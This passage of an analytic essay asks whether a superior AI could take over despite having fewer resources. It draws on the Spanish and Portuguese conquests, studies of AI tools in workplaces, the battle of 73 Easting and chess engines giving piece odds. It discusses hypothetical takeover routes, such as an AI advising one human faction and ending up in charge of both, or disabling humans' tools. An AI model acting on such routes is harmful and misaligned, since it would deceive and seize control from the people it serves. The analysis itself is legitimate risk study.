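The copying example also helps reconcile the two accounts of human power. A small difference in brains can matter a great deal if it determines whether knowledge accumulates at all. Gloor describes this as a threshold, with chimpanzees on one side and humans on the other. The comparison with AI would then hold only if there is another threshold above us.

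Vinding thinks there isn't another threshold of the same kind, because a species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and everything later is refinement. Barak and Edelman draw a parallel with computing. Once a machine is complex enough, it can in principle carry out any computation that any other machine can, and from then on its limits are resources such as time and memory. Those limits can still decide a contest, since an opponent who needs a thousand years to work out the right move will lose. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues more specifically that when humans began to accumulate culture, they could suddenly draw on a resource that evolution had left almost unused, and that AI research has no similar untapped reserve, of a factor of about a billion. This argument is about how quickly AI improves, so an AI might still gain power without crossing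 any new threshold, by using what humans have already accumulated.

### An heir to everything written down

Under the cultural account, AI systems may be in an even stronger position than people who think only about individual intelligence would expect. A lone genius like Alice can do little, which seems to make takeover less likely, but a new AI can learn from the internet. Grace concedes that AI systems are probably better than humans at extracting information from the shared stock of knowledge and at coordinating.

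Some of what humans have accumulated isn't written down. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory lets its owner benefit from the builders' thinking even if the owner couldn't explain it. Baumann adds that some tools need a body. Grace expects AI systems to be able to learn much of this too, provided humans give them the same opportunities.

An AI's ability to copy itself could matter more than its ability to read. A human expert takes decades to train and dies with much of what they know, while copies of an AI can each learn something different and share it. This weakens the objection about the Manhattan Project, since an AI with enough computing power could run enough copies to do the work of a hundred thousand researchers. However, many of the project's workers were building and running plants, which copies of a program can't do. Grace agrees that the total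 quantity of thinking is what counts. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could. We can't tell where an AI falls in this very wide range just from knowing that it is smarter than a person.

In the podcast episode *AI 2027* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel raised the cultural account with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They had just published a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027 and then far surpass humans. Patel cited Henrich's point that a clever European could starve in a place full of food, because finding it depended on knowledge that local people had built up over many generations.

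Alexander called this an unfair comparison because Aboriginal Australians had a 50,000-year head start. He argued that a team of ethnobotanists could find out which Australian plants are safe to eat in much less time. A superintelligence would also start out behind, he thought, but it would catch up quickly because it would think faster, learn from fewer examples and divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies. Patel answered that the two of them did expect AI to overcome something like a huge head start, since they imagined it making centuries of technological progress in a few years.

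Alexander says his ethnobotanists would be using "all the top technology". They would bring chemistry, laboratory equipment and the habit of running controlled tests. So the example shows that people with one body of accumulated knowledge can quickly catch up with people who have another, but not that a brilliant mind could do so without such knowledge or tools.

Kokotajlo preferred a comparison with modern people who travel back to the Roman Empire, knowing roughly what an industrial revolution involves but having none of the practical skills. The real one came about 2,000 years later, so achieving it in 200 years would be a tenfold speed-up, and in 20 years a hundredfold one. Patel thought humans who knew how history had gone would do better than a superintelligence that didn't. Kokotajlo guessed the opposite, because a superintelligence could work out from first principles that machines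 might run on steam, and would need less trial and error to build them. An AI today has hindsight for every technology people have written about. When developing a weapon nobody has built, it would be more like the superintelligence in Rome, and Patel and Kokotajlo's disagreement would matter a great deal.

### Three small forces that won

Wars of conquest provide another kind of evidence, because the two sides had similar brains but different tools. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, collected three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020).

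Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Then he had to fight his way out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, with heavy losses. He returned and won in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

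Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor in apparent peace, then captured him in an ambush, although some 40,000 Inca troops were nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook. The Spaniards then ruled through the captive emperor and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. His enemies had more cannons than he did in several of his battles.

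Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. Steel armour, horses and guns helped, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He suggests that the Europeans' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise. They had gained this skill from earlier conquests. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent over a century taking ports around Africa.

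Kokotajlo concludes from this that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more resources than its opponents, to take over. It might only need to be as cunning relative to humans as Cortés was relative to the Aztecs. For example, it could advise one human faction in a war against another and end up in charge of both.

Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says smallpox, which swept through Tenochtitlán in 1521, contributed as much to the city's fall as weapons and strategy did. In the comments on his post, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox came only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that a gigantic army still defended the capital at the end. He thinks disease helped mostly by causing chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Afonso had no such help,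 which makes his the cleanest of the three cases, but he also wanted much less, taking ports rather than empires. He had better ships than his enemies and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

The role of local allies is harder to dismiss. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army in the final assault on Tenochtitlán. Cortés's 1,000 men were a small part of a very large revolt that he led against the empire, and he then cheated the people who had fought beside him. We would expect this from the contest formulas when one side is divided, and Cortés's chances were always better than the number of Spaniards suggests. Kokotajlo would probably agree, since he credits diplomacy for much of the success and finds it remarkable that the Spaniards managed it while fighting among themselves.

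The Europeans had equipment and experience that others had accumulated for them, so they need not have had better brains to win. Their conquests show how much a modest lead in equipment and experience can achieve. To apply this to AI, Kokotajlo has to assume that superior intelligence would bring the same benefits as superior experience, and he says only that "perhaps" it would. An AI could read about every conquest on record, but so can its opponents. People today have also had decades of warnings about AI takeover, whereas the Aztecs had never heard of Cortés.

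## When shared tools widen an advantage and when they narrow it

Unlike the Aztecs, who had no horses or steel swords, humans facing a hostile AI could use many of the same tools as their opponent, including other AI systems. Under the contest formulas, a tool that both sides have helps the more skilled side if it increases the ratio between their skills, and the less skilled side if it reduces that ratio. Offices, stock markets, a debating competition and a tank battle provide some evidence about which effect to expect.

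### Cranes and hammers

Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, use a comparison with physical tools to ask how AI will affect differences in cognitive ability. A weak person can lift almost as much as a strong one with a crane, because the crane supplies the strength. With a hammer or a sword, the stronger person can still swing faster and for longer.

Suppose the quality of a lawyer's work is their research multiplied by their judgment. One lawyer scores 4 on both and another scores 2 on both, so their work is worth 16 and 4. If both get software that does research at a level of 10, their work is worth 40 and 20. The better lawyer's work is now twice as good instead of four times as good, because the weaker lawyer's poor research no longer matters.

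But the software may sometimes invent precedents. If only the better lawyer catches them, the weaker lawyer's research may end up no better than before. The scores are then 40 and 4, so the better lawyer is ten times as good. The software is the same in both cases, but in this one people need judgment to benefit from it.

The economist Loury (2026) compares tools that narrow an advantage to eyeglasses, which stopped bad eyesight from keeping people out of most jobs without giving everyone the vision of a hawk. His example of a tool that widens an advantage is an AI system that writes a polished financial report in seconds. A beginner may accept the report as it is, whereas an experienced analyst will check the assumptions and sometimes throw it away.

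### A model of tools for thinking

Steve Jobs called computers bicycles for the mind. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model what such tools do for people with different abilities. They imagine somebody improving a piece of work in rounds, such as an engineer refining a design. Each round draws on three abilities:

- *Opportunity judgment* is the chance of spotting something to improve. When the worker can't find anything more, the work stops.
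- *Implementation skill* is how far each unit of effort goes in making the improvement.
- *Payoff judgment* is the chance of knowing what to do with the result, as when a doctor knows how to treat the disease they have just diagnosed.

A cognitive tool makes success likelier or cheaper for a given amount of effort, and it also makes extra effort less worthwhile.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that opportunity judgment always complements such a tool. If a worker spots another improvement with probability γ in each round, the expected number of improvements is

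γ / (1 − γ)

which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 4 for γ = 0.8. Suppose a tool doubles the net value of each improvement from 1 to 2. The sharper worker's total goes from 9 to 18 and the other's from 4 to 8. Anything that makes improvements more valuable is worth most to the person who finds the most of them. But the sharper worker was 2.25 times as productive before and is still 2.25 times as productive, so the tool wouldn't change the odds in a contest that depends on ratios.

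Implementation skill is a substitute for the tool. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues solve completely, each improvement has an expected net value of

α²Δ²*s*/4 + θ/*s*

where *s* is implementation skill, α is payoff judgment, Δ is the value of a successful improvement and θ is the quality of the tool. The first term is what the worker achieves alone, and the second is what the tool adds. Someone with half the skill gets twice as much from the tool, because it replaces work that would have cost them twice the effort. With αΔ = 2, workers with skills of 1 and 0.5 achieve 1 and 0.5 without a tool. A tool of quality 0.1 raises this to 1.1 and 0.7, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.6.

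A tool could raise or lower the value of payoff judgment. A more accurate diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who can act on it, which suggests that the tool complements payoff judgment. But people with a good tool put in less effort of their own. If their effort drops enough, their final accuracy falls, and knowing the right treatment is worth less. In the solved version these effects cancel exactly, so the tool adds the same amount whatever the worker's payoff judgment. This narrows the ratio between good and bad judges' results, as the reference book that gives everyone the same answers did.

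If workers differ enough in implementation skill, early versions of a tool reduce inequality by doing the part that weaker workers found hard. Later versions increase it, because differences in the ability to spot opportunities then matter most. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI is still at the early stage, which would explain why most workplace studies find that it narrows gaps, even though computers increased inequality. But they measure inequality by the variance of output, which they point out can rise while relative inequality falls. A later rise in inequality by this measure would therefore not necessarily improve the stronger side's odds in a contest.

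Loury expects the opposite order, with AI amplifying ability first and spreading its benefits later. He has in mind the years people need to learn to use a tool well, whereas everyone in the model uses it perfectly from the first day.

Researchers have rarely measured implementation and judgment separately. Agrawal and colleagues discuss one exception, a university debating competition in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. The tool made weaker debaters' arguments clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. If clarity depends on implementation and the other qualities depend on judgment, the tool narrowed the gap in implementation and widened the gap in judgment.

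### Tanks in a sandstorm

In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argues that technology multiplied the effect of a gap in skill, and that neither of the usual explanations, the coalition's far better weapons or the Iraqis' poor fighting, accounts for so few losses by itself.

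Biddle's main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a US cavalry regiment met a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had made two basic mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions and didn't stop shells. Their forward observers failed to warn the main force, and many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run for shelter.

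The US Army and a research institute rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, then fought it again with different skills and weapons.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis avoid both mistakes | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly | about 2 |
| Both mistakes, US has no thermal sights | 16 |
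| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly, US has no thermal sights | 39 |
| Both mistakes, US has no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes, US attackers arrive strung out | more than 25 |

Thermal sights let the American gunners see exposed tanks through the storm, but a properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew spots a target. The shooting then starts at short range, where the sights are much less of an advantage.

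With all their technology, the simulated Americans lost almost 25 times as many vehicles to a careful opponent as to a careless one. Without thermal sights and control of the air, they lost 40 vehicles even to the careless one. They had only 68, so a careful opponent couldn't have destroyed twice as many. The technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. With it, correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still win by exploiting the other. If an AI had a similarly broad lead in tools, humans might have to defend themselves almost perfectly.

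Only one side had the sights and aircraft, though, and none of the simulations gave Iraqi tanks thermal sights. Biddle hypothesizes more broadly that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make little difference between equally skilled ones. That goes beyond what the simulations tested, but it fits the US Army's exercises in the Mojave Desert, where a well-drilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-designed T-72 tanks almost always beats units with the M1A1, the more advanced tank that the Americans used at 73 Easting.

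Skill in this battle also had more to do with training and discipline than with reasoning. A one-word radio message could have warned the Iraqi crews, and Western armies routinely dig in. An assistant that got the Iraqi commander to warn his crews and dig in could have led to far heavier American losses, though in the simulation either step alone made little difference.

### Advice that only some people can use

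Business advice is harder to use than a finished piece of text, because the owner still has to decide what to do with it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya. They randomly assigned some to receive a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers tracked everyone's revenue and profits for two months.

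On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But it made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse, and those above it do about 15% better. The gain is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval just includes zero, but the interval for the difference between the groups does not. If a business had been twice as strong as a rival, changes of this size would make it about 2.6 times as strong. In a contest with *m* = 1, its chance of winning would rise from 67% to 72%.

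Otis and colleagues first thought that the weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead suggests that the difference came from which advice owners chose to follow, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. This looks a lot like payoff judgment, but some of the better businesses may have followed better advice because they could afford to. Monthly profits before the trial ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

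Financial knowledge made a similar difference in an experiment by Alex Kim and colleagues, which LeCompte describes in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. Participants read either raw transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with investors, or AI summaries written for people with little financial knowledge or for experienced investors. They then forecast the company's earnings and divided an imaginary $1,000 between two similar companies and cash. Compared with raw transcripts, summaries that matched the reader's level improved forecasts by 18% for sophisticated participants and by 7% for the rest. *Case Studies*, an online guide to AI in investment, gives figures for what seems to be the same experiment, with one-year returns up by 9.6% for more sophisticated investors and 1.7% for less sophisticated ones.

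But the experts got more technical summaries than the beginners, so these participants weren't all using the same tool. The experiment suggests that people who know more can make use of a richer tool, which is a little different from getting more out of an identical one. A survey of 2,175 private investors by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) similarly found that more sophisticated investors understood the strengths of generative AI better and made more use of them.

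AI has also narrowed some gaps across whole markets. Long before ChatGPT, institutional investors used expensive, hard-to-use AI software to digest earnings calls. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), free tools now appear to be shrinking the information gap between these institutions and some private investors. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that after ChatGPT came out, investors traded less on superior information in companies whose filings are complicated enough for AI to help with.

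These findings are compatible. The institutions were ahead partly because they had a tool that other people lacked, and sharing it removes that part of their lead. They may still be better at using it. Likewise, an AI system that was ahead of humans partly because of software it had written would lose some of its lead if humans got a copy. We couldn't tell how much without knowing where the rest of the lead came from.

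### Tools that do the hard part

Most workplace studies so far have found that AI helps weaker workers more. In one of the best known, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who had a generative AI assistant. According to Bigoni and colleagues, the assistant made inexperienced and less skilled agents substantially more productive but had little effect, or even a negative one, on the others. A code-completion tool also helped less able programmers, and surgical robots reduced the lead of the most skilled surgeons.

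The economist Lawrence Katz, reviewing this evidence, thinks AI mostly helps beginners because they can "quickly mimic the strategies of more experienced peers". Such an assistant gives less skilled workers the methods of skilled ones, so it does little for people who already use those methods. To help humans catch up with an AI in the same way, a tool would need abilities close to the AI's own. A tool that passed on the methods of the best human experts would make humans more equal to each other but wouldn't bring the best of them closer to the AI.

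Data from the spread of computers come closer to measuring the returns to cognitive advantage, because they separate education from cognitive ability. Three of Bigoni's co-authors compared people born in the United Kingdom in 1940–54, who had little exposure to computers at work, with those born in 1955–69 and 1970–84. The productivity gap between university graduates and people who stopped after secondary school grew from one group to the next. Among people with the same education, however, the gap between the top and bottom thirds in cognitive ability shrank. It shrank most among graduates in non-routine, cognitive jobs, where ability might be expected to matter most. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for graduates with low ability and fell slightly for those with high ability.

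While computers were spreading, education became more valuable and raw ability less so. This is some of the better evidence that tools can reduce the value of being clever, but Bigoni and colleagues caution that many other things changed in British society over those decades, that the sample covers only white people in one country, and that AI may not have the same effects as earlier computers.

Correspondence chess is an extreme case of narrowing. Players have days to think about each move and may consult engines, programs that play far better than any human. At the top level, the great majority of games now end in draws. If 95% of the games between two players are draws and the better player wins the rest, that player's expected score is 0.525, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. When both sides use engines this strong, there is very little room to improve on the engines'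 moves, and neither player can easily find a move that the other can't answer.

Chess engines can also widen the gap between strong and weak players. Bigoni and colleagues cite a study of chess learning in which access to AI helped strong players more than weak ones. Players can copy an engine's move during a game without understanding it, but they have to understand the move to learn from the engine between games.

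Draws also favour whoever is satisfied with things as they are. Humans control the world now, so they could accept a permanent stalemate with a hostile AI, whereas the AI would have to win. But we don't know whether a struggle for control has anything like a draw. The rules of chess stay fixed during a game, but in a struggle for control, a defence that works against every known attack may fail against a new one.

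### Humans with tools against AI agents

Grace argues that future AI agents, which pursue goals of their own, should be compared with humans who have the best AI tools of the same period, rather than with unaided humans, as they often are. If people keep getting tool versions of whatever AI systems can do, agents may never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks. Humans might still fall behind, but a smaller gap would mean less pressure to hand things over to AI systems, so humans would lose control more slowly and could do more to prevent it, for example by subsidising human involvement.

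Grace thinks an agent would still have three advantages. It may be impossible to train some abilities into a system without also producing an agent, in which case humans would have no equivalent tool. An agent also knows the final goal at every step, so it can make better choices than a set of tools that each handle one part of the problem. Finally, using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it often while shopping, whereas other people have to get out a calculator.

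This last advantage matters more for shorter tasks. Suppose an AI system needs one minute to make a decision and a human needs another five to read and approve it. Without the human, the system would be six times as fast. But if the decision takes a week of computation, the human's five minutes add only about 0.05%. Grace therefore expects agents to be much better in quickly changing strategic situations and only slightly better at large, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

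A commenter on Grace's article objected that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems working together will beat a human working with one, making the human a "third wheel". Chess seems to support this. Human players with engines could once beat engines playing alone, but engines are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a human who adds nothing and just plays the engine's moves is still about as strong as the engine, and Grace's argument depends on that. The chess evidence shows that the human is unnecessary, so an employer might well stop paying for one. But it doesn't show that a human with an engine would lose to an engine alone, if the human has enough time and knows not to overrule it.

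Agrawal and colleagues give a reason why humans might remain useful outside chess. They assume that a fully automated system's judgment must be fixed before the task begins, so it will miss some opportunities that a person would notice. These small losses add up. If a person spots the next improvement with probability 0.9 and the automated system is 10% worse, at 0.81, the person finds nine improvements on average before missing one, and the system finds only 4.3. To catch up, the system would have to get about 2.1 times as much value from each improvement. Better tools can even make full automation less attractive, because they increase what a person with good judgment can achieve. Agrawal and colleagues point out that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its telephone switching.

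However, an AI agent that can rethink its plan halfway through a task doesn't have fixed judgment, and the argument for takeover is about AI systems that reason better than people. If such an agent spotted the next improvement with probability 0.95, it would find 19 of them, compared with the person's nine. The person could still ask a tool for suggestions, which might close the gap again, but would then be relying on AI for judgment as well as implementation.

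Grace notes that employers may prefer humans with tools to AI agents of equal ability because employers can't verify what the agents want. This puts AI agents at a disadvantage in ordinary work, but in a conflict it could also become a problem for humans if their best tools were AI systems whose goals they couldn't verify.

### When equal tools keep rivals level

Rivals with the same tool are most likely to perform equally well if they can use its output as it is. A correspondence chess player can copy a good move without understanding it, but the owner of a Kenyan poultry farm had to decide which of the tool's suggestions to follow. It also helps to know one's limits. In an experiment that Bigoni and colleagues mention, people who knew they had low ability gained the most from working with AI, presumably because they were more willing to take its advice.

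Time is another condition. Bigoni and colleagues predict that with a tight time limit, AI would help high-ability people more, because asking good questions and checking the answers both take time and thought. Without a limit, people with less ability could catch up. They proposed an experiment to test this but hadn't yet run it, though the prediction fits Grace's point about fast tasks. Humans with good tools would have a better chance of keeping up with a hostile AI in a conflict lasting years than in one lasting an afternoon.

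Both sides must also keep getting the tools. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risks would explain) 2–4% a year higher, while other kinds of fund didn't benefit. But such leads may not last. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* finds that funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds in the early years, but that this lead then declined even for the first adopters, possibly because competitors caught up. If copying a rival's tools takes long enough, a takeover could be over before the other side catches up.

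A tool that made both sides equally skilled would still leave their resources unequal. In the earlier example, side A was twice as skilled as B but had a tenth of its resources, and won 17% of the time with *m* = 1. With equal skill, A would win only 9% of the time. Equal tools would therefore favour humans as long as they had more computers, money and people. The same tools would favour AI systems if those systems came to control most of the world's computing power.

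Finally, the tools have to keep working during the conflict. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better on practice exercises but worse in a later exam without it. People who depend on AI systems could be in a similar position if those systems failed, or if a hostile AI disabled them or turned them against their users. The shared tool that adds 8 to both sides' skill leaves A with a 10% chance of winning. If B's copy stopped working on the first day, B's strength would fall from 90 to 10, and A's chance would rise to 50%.

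## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for fewer means

When two chess players of very different strength want a close game, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting with fewer pieces. A player who gives queen odds, for example, starts without a queen. Chess engines now play far better than any human, so odds games against humans can test how much material a very large advantage in skill can replace. The pieces stand in for tools and resources, and are easy to count.

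### An amateur with an extra queen

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines, at several handicaps. Stockfish is rated 3,549 and titotal about 1,100, so the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a full set is worth 39.

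| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material, human v. engine | The human's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 v. 30 | Won nine games out of ten |
| Two bishops | 39 v. 33 | Won two out of four |
| Rook | 39 v. 34 | Won one out of about fifty |
| Knight | 39 v. 36 | Lost every game |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided big mistakes and traded pieces at every chance. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the material goes from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, so the human's lead grows from 30% to 50%. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

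An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops did, though it is worth only one point less. A rook starts the game trapped in a corner and is usually most useful near the end. Until the extra rook came out, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by then most of the lead was gone. Human armies and factories that take months to mobilise might similarly be of little help against a takeover that lasts weeks.

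A handicap is also worth less to a weaker player. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, 600 to someone rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He argued that the details hardly matter, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. In reply, titotal pointed out that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, and that some shortages are too severe for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

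### Engines that play for mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for this test because it picks its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. Suppose an engine is a queen down against a human and has two possible moves. After a quiet move, the human has many good replies and makes a mistake 2% of the time. After a tricky move, the human has only one good reply and misses it 30% of the time, but finding it puts the human even further ahead. The tricky move is the better gamble against a human, but Stockfish plays the quiet one because a perfect opponent would find the right reply to the tricky one.

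Volunteers have since built engines for handicap play from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), this worked less well the more pieces were missing. The ordinary neural networks played as if missing bishops were still on the board.

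The volunteers then trained special networks on games in which one side starts with missing pieces and the other side imitates a human. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion thread started by Kaufman, he and another developer explain that each network needed 100,000 to 500,000 such games. The two sides never swap colours, so the network learns handicapped play for one colour and human play for the other. This lets the engine look for moves that humans are likely to miss.

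Changing the engine's search made it stronger still. An engine of this type explores a tree of possible moves and replies, and spends most of its effort on the ones that turn out well for whoever is moving. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) keeps this method for the engine's own moves, but freezes the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. From then on, the engine samples from the replies that looked good early on, including mistakes. Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

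| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. The deeper search found the answers to the engine's own traps, and the engine stopped setting traps because it wrongly assumed the opponent would find those answers too.

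These engines do more than exploit gullible humans. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler likewise writes that creating and keeping tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, even if doing so means giving up a couple of extra pawns.

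### How strong a human has to be

Joshi notes that before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. By late 2024, the new networks were beating grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against Aleksandr Lenderman, who had an extra knight and 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches with grandmasters at the same handicap.

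In spring 2025, a Leela bot playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14 points to 2 (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*). That score corresponds to a lead of about 340 rating points. The games were very fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. At the same speed, Nakamura also lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, but he drew a still faster match with an extra queen.

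In a stricter test in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players, mostly aged 12 to 23, competed for prize money with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at its usual fast pace on Kaufman's home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in 31 games the bot started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. It also won both games without one knight, and won one, drew three and lost one without either knight.

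Nobody won in Jerusalem with an accuracy score, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious error that made the game close, then usually won through further small errors. The five human winners simplified into a winning endgame.

In another handicap, queen for knight, the bot starts without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge from March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a game, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Several more grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, rated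 over 2,700 at fast chess, won by 20 to 14. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

A second challenge, against a bot missing both knights, opened on 21 March 2026. It offered the same prize for a winning score that included at least ten wins. The time limit was three minutes a game, with no added time. Kaufman expected that only a player about as strong as Xiong would win the prize.

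The table gives the approximate rating at which a human would score 50% against the Leela bots. For comparison, a typical international master is rated about 2,400.

| Missing from Leela's side | Fast games (about 3 minutes) | Slow games (90 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Well above Nakamura | 2,600 |
| Rook | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| Queen, in exchange for a knight | 2,600 | – |
| Both knights | A little under 2,600 | 2,000 |
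| Queen | Close to 2,400 | – |

The slow-game figures are Kaufman's rough estimates. He set some of them above the Jerusalem results because he suspects that the young players were better than their ratings. The very best humans can probably still win slow games with an extra knight. Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, thought so a month before it in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, and expected top players to improve further in a rematch once they had some experience. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led a slow match at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose it.

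Casual online games probably make the bots look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, graphs results by handicap, rating and speed. Its author won slightly more often than those results would predict. This may be because people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while people who keep losing stay at the same one, or because humans copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. The author still almost always lost at queen odds, and compared playing Leela to playing chess while tired.

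These results overturn titotal's estimate of how much a queen is worth. An extra queen was enough for someone rated 1,100 to beat Stockfish, but a player in a fast game needs to be more than a thousand points stronger than that just to break even against an engine built to play without a queen. Anyone estimating what an AI could do with few resources might make the same mistake by testing a system that was not trained to work with few resources.

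### Time and computing power

In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that fast games prove nothing because players make silly mistakes far too easily in them. Kaufman agreed that the bots' ratings fall by several hundred points at long time limits, but said that titled players are much harder to persuade to play long games for small prizes, and that cheats are harder to catch in those games.

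At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in fast games and 2,300 in slow ones. It played quickly in both, so the difference of about 600 points comes mostly from the extra time humans had to think. Over a 60-move game, a human player had about 5 minutes in the fast games and 120 in the slow ones, which were played in Jerusalem. That is about four and a half doublings, so each doubling of human thinking time lowered Leela's performance by roughly 130 points. If the Jerusalem players really were underrated, the true figure is lower, but the effect of time is still large. Leela at rook odds beat most of the world's elite in fast games and was a fair match for an international master in slow ones.

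Engines also play better when they compute for longer. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten observed that the best engines' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially. Each doubling of computation therefore adds roughly the same number of rating points.

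Joshi's results fit this pattern. If we treat the win rates as expected scores, search-contempt gained about 50 points per doubling between 100 and 800 positions, and about 44 per doubling between 800 and 20,000. Switching from ordinary search to search-contempt at 800 positions gained 160 points, the same gain as from eleven times the computing power, so a better model of the opponent can make up for having much less hardware.

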